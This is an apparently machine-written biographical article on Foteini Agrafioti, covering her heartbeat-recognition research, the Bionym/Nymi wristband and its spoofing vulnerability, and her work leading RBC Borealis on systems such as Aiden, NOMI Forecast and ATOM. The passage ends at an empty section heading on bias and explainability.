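# Foteini Agrafioti: from heartbeat recognition to chief science officer of RBC

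## Her engineering studies and doctoral research on recognising people by heartbeat

Foteini Agrafioti is a Greek-born electrical engineer and the chief science officer of Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). She studied engineering in Crete and then at the University of Toronto, where she wrote her doctoral thesis on recognising people by the electrical activity of their hearts. She co-founded the company Bionym (later Nymi) based on that research. In May 2016 she moved to RBC, where she built the bank's AI research institute, Borealis AI. Her official biography, RBC Borealis' *Foteini Agrafioti*, gives her full title as Senior Vice President, Data and AI and Chief Science Officer, and lists her as co-chair of the Advisory Council on AI, which advises Canada's federal government.

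### Degrees in Crete and Toronto

Agrafioti comes from Kozani, in northern Greece, and took her first degree at the Technical University of Crete. She described it as a B.S. in electrical engineering in *Biometrics for human identification*, a talk she gave as a master's student at Toronto, while the later profile *Changing the world of Biometrics* gives the subject as electronics and computer engineering. Greek Canada Reporter's *Greek Researcher Pioneers Heart ID* (2013) placed her at "the University of Crete in Chania", but the university in Chania is the Technical University, which is a separate institution from the University of Crete. The same article reports that she went to Toronto on a scholarship.

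University of Toronto pages give different years for Agrafioti's master's degree. The headline of an event page, *Foteini Agrafioti (ECE MASc 0T7, PhD 1T1)* (2024), gives 2007, written as "0T7" in the university's class notation. The library record for her master's thesis, *Robust Subject Recognition Using the Electrocardiogram* (Agrafioti, 2008), is better evidence than a headline, so 2008 is the safer year. Dimitrios Hatzinakos supervised both her master's and doctoral theses. The doctoral thesis is dated November 2011 but entered the university's repository on 5 January 2012. An IEEE Signal Processing Society notice about the doctoral thesis gives the same title, adviser and year.

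In an interview with the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE), Agrafioti recalled that she had trouble remembering her passwords and had come across a cardiology report explaining that every person's heart recording is different. The differences were a nuisance for cardiologists because they made universal diagnostic standards hard to set, but she saw that they could be used to identify people. Conferences at the time mostly wanted papers on irises, faces and fingerprints, and by her account they initially rejected the heartbeat work. Between 2006 and 2011 the Toronto researchers built large databases of recordings from volunteers on and around the campus. The work was eventually accepted, and a bibliographic index page, *Foteini Agrafioti*, lists at least 19 papers between 2008 and 2013, most of them on the heart signal.

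### How a biometric system decides

Biometric recognition means establishing or checking who someone is from a bodily or behavioural trait. When a user enrols, the system takes a reading and stores a reference version of it, called the template. It compares each later reading with a template by computing the distance between them. In verification, the user claims an identity ("I am Maria") and the system compares the reading only with Maria's template. In identification, the user makes no claim, so the system searches all its templates and returns the closest one or reports no match.

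Two readings from the same person never match exactly, so the designer sets a threshold, and the system accepts a reading if its distance from the stored one is below it. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that fall below the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that fall above it. Loosening the threshold increases false acceptances and reduces false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. At an EER of 10%, the system accepts one in ten impostors' attempts and rejects one in ten genuine users' attempts. Few real systems would use that threshold, since a bank vault needs a stricter one than a gym locker, but the EER gives a single figure for comparing methods, and lower is better.

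Identification is harder because each additional template is another chance of a false match. If a stranger has probability *f* of matching any one template, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of matching at least one of *n* templates is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1% and 100 people enrolled, that is about 63%.

### Why heartbeats differ

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time through electrodes on the skin. Every normal beat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave, a low bump, appears first, as the electrical signal spreads through the two upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex appears as the signal passes through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover electrically.

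The order is the same in nearly everybody, but the exact shape varies. Electrodes on the skin pick up the sum of currents from the whole heart muscle, and each part's contribution depends on its size, its distance and the direction in which the signal crosses it. A larger ventricle, or a heart at a slightly different angle in the chest, therefore gives a different trace. In her student talk, Agrafioti attributed the differences to the heart's size, exact location and anatomy, and to age, sex and relative body weight.

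In *ECG in Biometric Recognition*, Agrafioti (2011) argued for using the ECG over older biometric traits. Everyone alive has a heartbeat, and a genuine reading comes from a living body, whereas a photograph can stand in for a face. She also argued that the signal was permanent and robust to attack, a claim that other researchers later tested on the company's wristband. Most of her thesis deals with the difficulty that an ECG, unlike the fixed pattern of a fingerprint, is a continuous signal that varies from moment to moment in the same person, with recording noise, exercise and mood.

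### From a recording to a match

Earlier methods measured a heartbeat much as a cardiologist would. They located fiducial points, landmarks such as the start of the P wave or the end of the T wave, and used the heights and time gaps between them as features. But locating the wave boundaries exactly was still an open problem, according to her University of Toronto laboratory's 2010 project page, *Electrocardiogram Biometric Recognition*. P and T waves rise and fade gradually, so two reasonable algorithms can place the same boundary differently, which introduces errors into the features.

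The Toronto group's alternative was AC/LDA, short for autocorrelation followed by linear discriminant analysis. It treats a stretch of signal as a whole and needs no landmarks. In her doctorate, Agrafioti improved the method by adding a check on signal quality and adapting it to different kinds of deployment.

A filter first reduces the slow baseline drift caused by breathing and shifting electrodes, and the fast noise from muscle activity and mains power. ECG filters usually keep frequencies between roughly 0.5 and 40 cycles per second. The software then cuts the signal into windows of *N* samples. Each window must be long enough to hold more than one beat, but it can start anywhere in a beat.

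Next comes the autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles a copy of itself shifted by *m* samples. Writing *x*[*i*] for the samples in the window, the normalised version is

R[m] = ( Σ x[i] · x[i+m] ) / ( Σ x[i]² )

where the upper sum runs from *i* = 0 to *N* − *m* − 1 and the lower one over the whole window. Dividing by the lower sum makes R[0] equal to 1, so a stronger or weaker electrode contact, which scales the whole recording up or down, drops out of the result.

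A simple example shows why the starting point doesn't matter. Suppose a heartbeat consisted of the four values 0, 3, 1, 0, repeating forever. Over one full cycle, the squares add up to 10 and the products of neighbouring values add up to 3, so R[1] is 0.3. If we start two samples later, the cycle reads 1, 0, 0, 3, but both sums are the same (wrapping round to the next beat), so R[1] is still 0.3. This means R[1] can be calculated without finding the heartbeat's peak. In a real window of finite length, the edges change the result slightly, but this effect shrinks as the window grows.

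Autocorrelation discards some information about the order of events, so two different waveforms can look identical after this step. The same toy beat run backwards, 0, 1, 3, 0, also gives 0.3, and it matches the original at every other shift as well. Losing this detail is sensible if boundary errors were the larger problem, because the resulting features do not depend on an uncertain boundary. Small values of *m* compare points within one wave or one beat, while large values compare one beat with the next, so the results at large values change whenever the heart speeds up.

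Some windows are unfit to use, so the thesis adds a quality module based on the periodicity transform. For a candidate period of *p* samples, the transform averages all the values that lie *p* samples apart, which yields the repeating pattern closest to the data. The energy of that pattern divided by the energy of the data shows how much of the signal repeats. A clean run of heartbeats scores high at the right period. A jolt to the electrode lowers the score because it does not repeat.

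The surviving autocorrelation values form a long list of numbers, many of them of little use for telling people apart. Linear discriminant analysis looks for weighted combinations of them that vary a lot between people and little within one person. It needs training recordings labelled by person. From these it computes two matrices, *W* for the scatter of each person's readings around that person's own average, and *B* for the scatter of the personal averages around the overall average. It then finds the directions *v* that make this ratio as large as possible:

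J(v) = (vᵀBv) / (vᵀWv)

A feature that varies from minute to minute in the same person increases the denominator and gets less weight, even if it also differs between people. With *C* people in the training set, there are at most *C* − 1 useful directions, so the long list is reduced to a short one.

To match a new reading, the system projects it onto those directions and measures its distance from a template that went through the same steps. In verification it compares that distance with the threshold, and in identification it picks the nearest template.

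### Small groups, large populations and personal recognisers

Agrafioti examined the improved algorithm for use in small-scale systems, large-scale systems and distributed ones, where the checking happens at many separate points. The scale of a system affects how the algorithm can be trained. In a small office, every user can supply training recordings, and the algorithm learns to tell those people apart. A system for a large population cannot easily be retrained each time somebody joins, so the algorithm has to learn from a generic pool of other people, on the assumption that the features that distinguish them will also distinguish newcomers.

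Agrafioti adapted the algorithm to each setting and discussed the advantages and disadvantages. The weakness of a generic pool is that the directions that best distinguish its members may work poorly for distinguishing people outside it.

A recogniser fitted to a single user only has to distinguish that user from everybody else, so it can focus on whatever is unusual about that person's heartbeat. This favours a personal device that verifies its owner over a central system that identifies each person from among many.

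### Emotion and the moving template

Exercise mostly changes the heart rate, and Agrafioti held that suitable features could deal with this. Emotion is harder to handle because it also changes the shape of the ECG trace. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort, alters the heart's pace, how the electrical signal travels through the heart and how the ventricles recover. In a two-hour monitoring experiment described on her laboratory's page, the correlation between the current ECG and the stored template fell over time. The heart's anatomy had not changed during the experiment, and University of Toronto researchers attributed this kind of destabilisation to psychological changes.

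To study it, Agrafioti designed experiments to provoke emotional states. Psychologists commonly describe emotion along two scales, arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from unpleasant to pleasant). She distinguished active arousal, which arises while a person is doing something, from passive arousal, which arises from merely taking something in, and also aimed to induce positive and negative valence.

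To find emotional patterns in the ECG, Agrafioti adapted a method called empirical mode decomposition. The standard procedure draws one smooth curve through the signal's local peaks and another through its troughs, subtracts the average of the two curves, and repeats until what remains oscillates evenly around zero. This remainder is the first mode, the fastest oscillation in the signal. The procedure then subtracts that mode from the signal and starts again, extracting slower modes until only a trend is left. Unlike the fixed-frequency waves of ordinary frequency analysis, which suit a steady signal, these modes can change frequency from moment to moment, so a short-lived reaction may show up. Agrafioti used the modes' instantaneous frequency, together with measures of oscillation, to classify the person's state.

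From this analysis she identified psychological states that alter the ECG so much that matching may no longer be feasible. The index page *Foteini Agrafioti* also lists her 2012 paper on the subject, *ECG Pattern Analysis for Emotion Detection*, in an IEEE journal.

Agrafioti's solution was a system that monitors the heartbeat signal continuously and builds a new template from the current signal when it detects a change large enough that matching might fail. The system does not need to identify which emotion the user is feeling.

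An impostor also changes the signal, so if the system updates at the wrong moment, it will adopt the impostor's heartbeat as the new reference. The laboratory reported that its algorithms could update "without risking the identification performance". That is plausible in continuous monitoring, because the system can follow the same body from one reading to the next. It is much less plausible for a door that reads each user's heartbeat once each morning, with a day between readings, so template updating suits a sensor that stays on the body.

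In simulations, University of Toronto researchers found that updating improved recognition accuracy. The size of any such gain depends on how errors are counted. A pooled equal error rate (EER) applies one threshold to everyone's combined scores. Calculating a separate rate for each person and averaging the results usually makes a system look more accurate.

An example with two imaginary users shows how much the equal error rate (EER) can depend on whether users share a threshold. The first user's own readings lie at distance 1 from the template and impostors' readings at distance 2. For the second user, whose heart is more variable, the distances are 3 and 4. A personal threshold for each user separates genuine readings from impostors' perfectly, so the average of the two personal EERs is 0%. If both users instead share a threshold of 2.5, the system accepts every impostor who attacks the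 first user and refuses the second user every time, so the pooled EER is 50% even though the readings and the algorithm are the same.

Updating the template plausibly helps, since it becomes outdated. A fair measure of the gain would use the same subjects and the same kind of rate before and after updating.

### Costs that the thesis admits

Agrafioti acknowledged that the ECG has drawbacks. One is waiting time. A fingerprint reader needs a single image, but a resting heart beats about once a second, so recording several beats takes several seconds. A shorter recording reduces the wait but makes the autocorrelation less reliable. In continuous monitoring, such as that of a hospital patient, the delay hardly matters after the first reading.

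Using ECGs for identification also raises privacy concerns, because an ECG is a medical recording and whoever holds it may learn about the user's heart as well as their identity. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) points out that even anonymised ECG traces can reveal identifying information across large datasets.

Heart conditions also make recognition harder. A premature contraction produces a beat of the wrong shape at the wrong time, which will not match a template made from normal beats. Before Agrafioti finished her doctorate, the University of Toronto group had extended AC/LDA with a screening stage that used the signal's power distribution and complexity to exclude abnormal windows before matching. They reported a recognition rate of 96.2% with this design, with most of the errors in irregular recordings. Everyone has a heartbeat, but people with irregular ones would be harder to recognise,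 which qualifies the claim of universality.

Of the advantages of heartbeat recognition, permanence is the one on which later research has cast the most doubt. Deep learning has since overtaken hand-designed features such as AC/LDA, yet *Learning Cardiac Features* reports that accuracy drops substantially when training and test recordings are made days to years apart, enough to question whether the trait is permanent. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) takes a milder view, that identity information lasts for months or years with some degradation, and notes that large-scale evaluations remain scarce. *DE-PADA* (2025) still lists emotional state, the subject of her doctorate, as a cause of error, along with posture and physical activity.

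## Bionym, HeartID and the Nymi wristband

### Two founders and a patent filing

Agrafioti and Karl Martin founded Bionym in April 2011, seven months before the date on her doctoral thesis. Martin had studied in the same department and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, worked on the privacy of biometric data. He became chief executive and she became chief technology officer (SecureIDNews, *Company Spotlight*, 2013). Later accounts often mention only one founder. RBC Borealis writes that Agrafioti "founded" Nymi, while Finextra's *Heartbeat authentication firm Bionym raises $14 million* calls Martin "CEO and founder".

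Agrafioti's thesis lists a provisional patent filing from 2011. In the United States, a provisional filing secures an early date without examination and lapses after a year unless a full application follows. University of Toronto's *Bionym* lists Francis Bui, a professor, as her co-inventor on the research behind HeartID, the company's recognition software, but University of Toronto Magazine credits Agrafioti and Martin with inventing the later wristband.

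The university's Innovations and Partnerships Office helped the founders file a patent and write grant applications, and the company received about $300,000 in government grants. In autumn 2012 Bionym joined the first cohort of the Creative Destruction Lab, a year-long programme for start-ups at the university's business school. The lab helped it raise $1.4 million in seed money, which paid for staff, a downtown office and a prototype. Scotiabank Digital Banking Lab's *Nymi* (2019) dates that investment to August 2013.

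### From licensed software to a wristband

Bionym first planned to license HeartID to hardware makers, who would build heart sensors into their own products. Its demonstration model looked like a computer mouse. When a user gripped it, the computer recognised their heartbeat and logged them in. If the user handed the device to somebody else, the computer would detect the change and log off. This was close to the continuous monitoring in Agrafioti's thesis. She also suggested using HeartID in game controllers, tablets, phones, cars and even firearms.

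The University of Toronto said HeartID was more than 99% accurate, about the same as fingerprint systems, but did not describe the test. That figure means little without the separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection. If 99 of every 100 attempts in a test came from impostors, a system that rejected everybody would be 99% accurate. Later, in SecureIDNews' *Bionym taps into the heartbeat of biometric market* (2014), Martin cited research at the university on more than 1,000 subjects and said that HeartID might be more accurate than face recognition and could compete with high-end fingerprint systems. The article also gives no error rates.

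Martin explained the change of plan in CardioSource WorldNews' *The Heart Knows*. Bionym had been developing the software for military, corporate and consumer markets, but in most cases it came across as just a "better" or "different" fingerprint. In early 2013 the company realised that a wearable sensor, unlike a fingerprint reader on a laptop, could keep its wearer logged in to everything nearby. In SEN's *Bionym Develops Heart Beat-Based Biometric Wristband*, Martin said the novelty lay less in the ECG technology than in "the marriage of that technology in a wearable form factor".

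In May 2013 Martin still planned to license HeartID as a software kit that other manufacturers could combine with off-the-shelf ECG sensors, as well as offering it as a wristband.

### How the wristband worked

An ECG sensor measures the voltage between two points on the body. Two electrodes on the same wrist would pick up almost the same voltage from the heart, so the Nymi wristband had one electrode against the wrist and another on top, which the wearer touched with a finger of the other hand. The band could then measure the voltage between the two arms.

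*Broken Hearted* (Eberz, Patané and colleagues, 2017) describes how the band worked. To enrol, the user paired it with an app on a phone or tablet, checking that a pattern of lights on the band matched the pattern on the screen. The band and the app established a shared secret key. The user then touched the top electrode until the app had collected enough clean signal to make a template, which it encrypted and stored on the phone. At that stage the band held only the key.

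The user had to activate the band each time they put it on. They opened the app and touched the top electrode again, and the app compared the incoming heartbeats with the template. One or several matching beats were enough. If none matched within 60 seconds, the app rejected the user. The user could enter a backup password instead. Martin said that activation took a few seconds. Wareable's *Nymi wants to give simplified password protection with its wristband* describes a demonstration in which it took about a minute, and sometimes less.

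Once activated, the band stopped checking the heartbeat. Two pins inside the buckle touched while the clasp was closed, and opening the clasp broke the contact and locked the band. Until then, the band could wirelessly confirm the wearer's identity to any paired device, without the device needing the heartbeat data. Each device shared its own secret key with the band and used a challenge-response protocol, in which the device sent a new random number, the band used the key to compute an answer, and the device checked that answer. An eavesdropper could not reuse a recorded answer, because the next exchange used a different number.

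The band sent these confirmations over Bluetooth, and a later version added near-field communication, the short-range radio in contactless cards, for door readers and payments. A motion sensor let the wearer give commands by gesture. Martin gave the example of a car that would open the driver's door for one gesture and the boot for another.

Bionym said the system had three security factors: the heartbeat, the wristband and the registered phone. Vernon Crabtree, a reader commenting on Finextra, objected that there were only two, because the wristband and the phone are both things the user possesses. He was right by the usual classification (something you know, something you have, something you are), although a thief would still need both objects.

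### One check a day instead of continuous checking

Some press coverage, such as SecureIDNews' *Heartbeat band authenticates for physical and logical access using BLE, NFC* (2016), described the band as authenticating its wearer continuously. Martin had already told CardioSource WorldNews that the band did not capture the ECG continuously, because a reading required the other hand. Eberz and colleagues likewise concluded that the band identified the user once and then relied on the clasp to detect a possible change of wearer.

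In her thesis, Agrafioti aimed for continuous monitoring, with a template that was updated as the ECG signal changed. The wristband stayed on the body, but its ECG readings could be a day apart, so it lost most of the benefit of that design.

The simpler design did avoid the problem of exercise or fear disturbing the match. The band checked the wearer's heartbeat only at activation, so someone who put it on while calm would stay logged in even if their heartbeat later changed.

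HeartID still had to recognise the same person on different days. Martin said that it ignored intervals and amplitudes and used "second-order statistics" of the waveform's overall shape. Autocorrelation, the first half of the AC/LDA method in Agrafioti's thesis, is a statistic of this kind. Martin expected the software to learn gradual changes in the heartbeat, but acknowledged that a user might have to enrol again after a heart attack.

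### The launch and Agrafioti's departure

Bionym launched the Nymi on 11 September 2013 (University of Toronto, 2013), and *The New York Times*, *Popular Science* and TechCrunch covered the launch. The company took advance orders at $79 and promised delivery in early 2014. By that winter it had sold about 7,000 units, worth roughly $550,000 at that price, but had not yet delivered them.

Agrafioti probably left soon afterwards. The Org, a website that publishes companies' organisation charts, lists her as chief technology officer from August 2011 to February 2014. It is the only source for the month she left, and its starting date is four months after the company was founded. University of Toronto Magazine still described her as chief technology officer in its winter 2013–14 issue, and by October 2014 she had joined Architech, a custom software and design company.

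She stayed at Architech until February 2016, according to both The Org and *Changing the world of Biometrics*. The Org gives her title as chief information officer, but the profile gives it as chief innovation officer. The second is more likely, because a biography for Canada's Top 40 Under 40, a business award, calls her "CIO" and adds that she led research and innovation, which is not the usual job of a chief information officer.

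At Architech she founded Architech Labs to study how people interact with computers. She was experimenting with affective computing, which deals with how machines recognize human emotion. She had already studied emotion in her doctorate, and now described emotional intelligence as "the last barrier to meaningful human-computer interaction".

### Nymi after Agrafioti

If the February date is right, Bionym raised most of its money after she left. In September 2014 it closed a US$14 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Ignition Partners and Relay Ventures. MasterCard, Salesforce Ventures and Export Development Canada, a government-owned lender, also took part. Advance orders had reached 10,000 by then. The company began shipping bands to software developers that autumn, as Biometric Update's *Bionym begins shipping biometric wearable Nymi Band to developer community* reported.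 It also renamed itself Nymi, after its product.

Nymi never launched the band for consumers. By April 2016 it had shipped a "few thousand" developer kits but had nothing on general sale, and it was preparing a version for large companies. Martin told Wareable that some consumer features would take years to develop and that Nymi's technology might instead end up inside other companies' wearables. Wareable blamed competition from the Apple Watch and Fitbit, which a plain security band would have had to displace from people's wrists. RBC was among the banks that had tested the band for payments by that April. Agrafioti joined RBC the next month, about two years after she had apparently left Nymi.

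The workplace business lasted. The Scotiabank Digital Banking Lab lists further investments of $5.9 million in 2016 and $15 million in 2017, and dates the band's use in manufacturing to 2018. The band suits drug factories because workers in gloves and protective clothing share terminals and must sign electronically for many steps. Martin was still chief executive in January 2019. In April 2022 the software engineering company Innominds acquired Nymi, then led by Dave Rai, and kept it in Toronto as a subsidiary. When Nymi launched the Nymi Band 4 in February 2025, it said 14 of the 15 largest drug manufacturers were customers.

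The heartbeat has become less important to the product. By October 2020, wearers of the Nymi Band 3.0 were starting the day with a fingerprint, after which the band detected their heartbeat, according to Biometric Update's *Nymi wearable biometrics with HID Global credentials power touchless workplace authentication*. The Band 4 also begins with a fingerprint. Fingerprint Cards, which supplies the sensor, describes this process in *Nymi Band 4 integrates with Fingerprints for secure biometric authentication* (2025) without mentioning ECG. Biometric Update's *Nymi integrates Fingerprint Cards sensor in latest multi-biometric wearable* says the heartbeat keeps the wearer authenticated after the fingerprint check. In both accounts, the first identification of the day no longer depends on the method Agrafioti brought to the company.

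Nymi was still working in the drug industry in July 2025, when it announced a partnership with Caliber Technologies on electronic signatures. In *Nymi, Caliber partner on passwordless authentication for pharma manufacturing*, Whooley (2025) described the band simply as a device that authenticates users by fingerprint.

### Was HeartID the first?

HeartID's technology had predecessors, so the Top 40 Under 40 biography is wrong to call it the "first-ever biometric technology" to authenticate people by their cardiac rhythms. The Creative Destruction Lab's biography of Agrafioti makes nearly the same error. Her thesis surveys earlier work on ECG recognition, including the landmark-based methods that the Toronto group set out to replace. Martin told SEN that the idea went back nearly 40 years, which puts it in the 1970s, and that research groups around the world had been working on automated versions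 for a decade.

Martin made a narrower claim for the Toronto research, that it offered a reliable way to extract the heartbeat's overall shape from noisy, real-world recordings. Agrafioti also claimed less in the University of Toronto's article, saying that HeartID was "currently the only commercially available" system of its kind. This is plausible, although Bionym was only in the early stages of licensing it at the time. The university's description of the Nymi as the first wearable authentication device to use the heartbeat is plausible too. Agrafioti helped turn an existing research idea into a product, so "first" is defensible only for the product.

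### Faking a heartbeat

Agrafioti wrote in her thesis that she knew of no way to fake an ECG and present it to a recognition system, and Nymi later repeated the point almost word for word in its white paper on the band's security. She also told University of Toronto Magazine that fooling the wristband with a false heartbeat would be extremely difficult.

Eberz and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested this on the Nymi Band and published the result in 2017. They collected heart recordings from 41 people in two sets of experiments. They got past the heartbeat check in 81% of attempts using data recorded on the band itself, and in 43% to 62% using data from other heart monitors, depending on how they processed the recordings. The band tests were part of the second set, so these percentages probably come from fewer than 41 people, but even the lowest is far too high for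 a security device. The researchers expected other ECG systems to have the same basic weakness.

The study's attack defeated only the heartbeat check. An attacker would also need a usable recording of the victim's heart, the victim's wristband and the phone registered to it. The wristband and phone may be easy to steal together, since a person who takes the band off may well leave it beside the phone. The recording is harder to get, but a victim cannot replace a heartbeat as they would a stolen password. Agrafioti had counted the heartbeat's permanence among its advantages, but the more permanent the trait is, the longer a stolen recording remains useful.

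## Chief science officer at RBC and head of Borealis AI

Agrafioti joined RBC in May 2016. According to her RBC Borealis biography, she arrived as chief science officer. The biography also calls her co-founder and head of the research institute, without naming any other founder. Press reports from the institute's first months described her only as head of RBC Research, which could suggest that she became chief science officer later.

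### Why a bank wanted a research institute

Agrafioti explained the bank's reasons in *RBC’s chief science officer on AI, bias and explainability*, a winter 2020 magazine interview from Rotman Insights Hub. Banks had long used statistical models to estimate risk and catch fraud, and machine learning could improve them. RBC also wanted to work out what banking would look like in the future, and to own inventions that would keep it competitive for years. Groups like this were common at technology companies but rare at banks.

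Recruitment was another reason. Agrafioti said that many of Canada's brightest computer scientists were inventing important methods at home and then leaving for the United States. RBC, one of the country's largest employers, wanted to offer jobs interesting enough to keep them. It let its researchers publish, and RBC Borealis says it has published more than 50 papers in journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. A bank can publish without giving its work away to competitors, because it can patent a method before describing it and keep its customer data private.

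### From RBC Research to RBC Borealis

The institute began as RBC Research in Machine Learning. In October 2016 RBC announced that Agrafioti would head the institute, which would occupy space in a University of Toronto centre for entrepreneurs, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence research and startups at U of T get boost* (2016). Her team was to publish research with academics from Toronto and elsewhere. RBC also became a founding partner of the machine-learning programme at the Creative Destruction Lab, which had helped Bionym raise its seed money.

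In January 2017 RBC announced a second laboratory, in Edmonton, and recruited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. O'Neill (2017), in *Royal Bank Of Canada Hires Artificial Intelligence Luminary*, described this as a hiring, but Sutton's post was head academic adviser. According to BrainStation's *RBC Research Recruits Artificial Intelligence Expert to Lead Machine Learning Lab*, the laboratory planned to work with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute and offer internships to University of Alberta students.

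By 2019 the institute was called Borealis AI. It had about a hundred employees at the time of the Rotman interview. In January 2024, Agrafioti oversaw "over 100" researchers and engineers, according to the University of Toronto's *Borealis AI's Impact on RBC Businesses and the Evolution of Finance* (2024). Verdict reported that Borealis AI later merged with the bank's data platform and architecture teams to form RBC Borealis.

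Agrafioti's responsibilities also widened. According to her 2022 biography on the technology news site BetaKit, she was responsible for the institute and for RBC's intellectual property in AI. Her current biography also lists the bank's data services, AI products and machine-learning platforms, the shared systems on which staff build and run models.

### Aiden: learning to buy shares gradually

RBC Capital Markets, RBC's investment bank, launched Aiden with Borealis AI in October 2020. Aiden is a trading system that handles large orders for clients. Buying all the shares in a large order at once uses up the cheapest offers and pushes up the price. RBC Borealis gives the example of a buyer who wants 1,750 shares at no more than 166.01 each. Sellers are offering 500 at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01, so the buyer gets 750. The other 1,000 have to wait because the remaining offers are above the buyer's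 limit. Buying slowly avoids this, but the price may rise in the meantime.

Aiden's first version tries to beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the market's trades in the period, counting each trade by its size:

VWAP = ( Σ price × volume ) / ( Σ volume )

If the market trades 600 shares at $10.00 and 400 at $10.10, the VWAP is $10.04. A buyer who paid $10.02 on average paid two cents a share less than the VWAP, or $1,000 less on an order of 50,000 shares.

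At each step, Aiden's neural network takes in several hundred numbers. Some describe the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Others describe Aiden's position, such as how many shares it still has to buy. The network assigns a probability to each of several levels of aggressiveness, from doing nothing or cancelling an order to buying immediately at the sellers' price. Aiden draws one level at random according to those probabilities, and a separate program turns it into an order.

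The reward depends on how Aiden's prices compare with the VWAP. Since nobody knows the VWAP until the period ends, the system has to work out afterwards which of its many decisions helped. A second output of the network, the critic, predicts the total reward from the current position. Training makes an action more likely in similar conditions if the result is better than predicted, and less likely if it is worse.

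A single lucky trade could change the network too much, so Aiden uses a method called proximal policy optimisation, which limits each update. Let *f* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and Ψ the reward minus the critic's prediction. Training tries to maximise the average of

min(f, 1 + ε) · Ψ when Ψ is positive, and max(f, 1 − ε) · Ψ otherwise

where ε is a small number that the designers choose. With ε at 0.2, an action that had a 10% probability and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%. (RBC Borealis prints the formula with an extra Ψ inside the brackets, apparently by mistake.)

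RBC trained Aiden in a simulated market built from historical trading data, which ran faster than real time and put no money at risk. Several copies of Aiden could also compete and learn from one another. Any such simulation is limited because past data cannot show how other traders would have reacted to Aiden's orders.

RBC has given little evidence of how well Aiden works. In the launch announcement from RBC Capital Markets (2020), its head of algorithmic share trading said that Aiden could "significantly reduce slippage" (the gap between the expected and the actual price) against the VWAP in US shares, but gave no figure. The announcement's figure of more than 32 million calculations per order measures computing effort, not trading results. The technical article has no performance figures either. A convincing test would randomly assign similar orders to Aiden and an older algorithm, then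 compare their average slippage.

A second version, Aiden Arrival, followed in 2022. Arrival algorithms try to trade close to the price at the time the order came in. If that price was $10.00, the buyer who paid $10.02 beat the VWAP but did two cents worse than the arrival price. RBC later launched Aiden in the UK and Europe, according to a sponsored article in The TRADE. WatersTechnology's *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reported that the bank planned to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

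RBC now also gives the name Aiden to a set of AI assistants for its Capital Markets staff. RBC (2026) reports that one of them drafts research reports up to 95% faster. This figure does not apply to the trading system.

### NOMI Forecast: predicting the next week's payments

NOMI Forecast, launched in late 2021, was the first retail banking product to use Borealis AI's technology. It shows users of RBC's mobile app which pre-authorised payments, such as mortgage instalments and subscriptions, are due over the next seven days. For example, a customer with $900 in the account, $850 of rent due on Thursday and an $80 phone bill due on Friday could cover either payment, but the forecast shows that the balance will be $30 short for both.

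The software has to predict the date and amount of each payment. It uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to find patterns in past transactions. The team started with pre-authorised payments because they make up about half of all transactions in a chequing account, according to RBC's *Banking on the future*. The algorithm can also predict transfers and cheques, which are less regular.

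RBC Borealis' *NOMI Forecast* lists related research, including a 2019 paper on stochastic point processes. These mathematical models describe events that happen at irregular times and give the probability that the next event will come at each possible moment, given the events so far. Such models suit the problem well, although the list does not show that the product uses the one in the paper.

RBC describes the predictions as highly accurate but gives no error rate. Its figure of 1.7 million predictions reflects how much customers used the feature in its early months. A better measure of accuracy would be how often the feature predicted the right date and amount. It would count payments the feature failed to predict separately from false alarms, because an unpredicted payment could leave a customer overdrawn.

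### ATOM: one model for many banking tasks

ATOM, short for Asynchronous Temporal Model, is a foundation model, meaning that RBC trains it once on a very large dataset and then adapts it to many tasks. The dataset consists of financial records, including billions of customer transactions. RBC Borealis' *ATOM* compares the model to language models, which first learn from huge amounts of text. Borealis first developed ATOM in 2023, and RBC announced it in the summer of 2025, when Agrafioti said it "represents the future of banking at RBC", as Thomas (2025) reported.

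"Asynchronous" refers to events that come at irregular intervals. Suppose two customers each spend $1,200 a month, one in even weekly amounts and the other within two days of being paid. Their monthly totals are identical, but a model that is given the time of each transaction can use the difference in timing, for instance to estimate who is likely to run short of money before the next payday.

RBC used ATOM in 15 products and processes in 2025, according to DMN's *Taps veteran tech executive to lead team*. In lending, ATOM uses card, account and rewards data to help decide how much credit to offer. RBC has publicised a speed of up to 10 billion transactions a minute. Wealth Professional's *RBC applies proprietary AI model to credit decisions and rewards data* attributes that speed to ATOM, but FStech's *RBC launches AI model developed by own research institute* attributes it to Lumina, the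 data platform ATOM runs on. FStech's version is more plausible, because it describes Lumina as the system that collects the data and lets scientists process it. Either way, the figure measures capacity, so it doesn't show whether ATOM predicts better than the models it replaced.

### What RBC credits to Agrafioti

RBC's claim for Agrafioti is fairly modest. Her biography says that the institute, "under her leadership", contributed to Aiden and NOMI Forecast, but it does not call her the inventor of either. Some of the people who did the technical work are on record.

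RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* lists six authors for the technical article on Aiden: Burhani, Ding, Hernandez-Leal, Prince, Shi and Szeto. Part of the work predates Agrafioti's arrival. According to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC’s Aiden project* (2021), Aiden came out of five years of deep-learning experiments at RBC Capital Markets, which followed five years of thinking about what good trade execution would require. Counting back from the 2020 launch, the experiments began around 2015 and the earlier work around 2010.

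RBC names ten Borealis team members for NOMI Forecast, including engineering lead Payam Sabzmeydani. Maryam Khoshyomn led the product on the bank's digital side. Staff researcher Mohamed Ahmed presented ATOM's design in a NeurIPS talk listed as *ATOM*. Greg Mori leads AI research at the institute.

Agrafioti contributed by building and running the organisation where many of these people worked. That was a substantial achievement, but it differed from her doctoral work, in which she improved the recognition method herself.

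### Her views on bias and explainability

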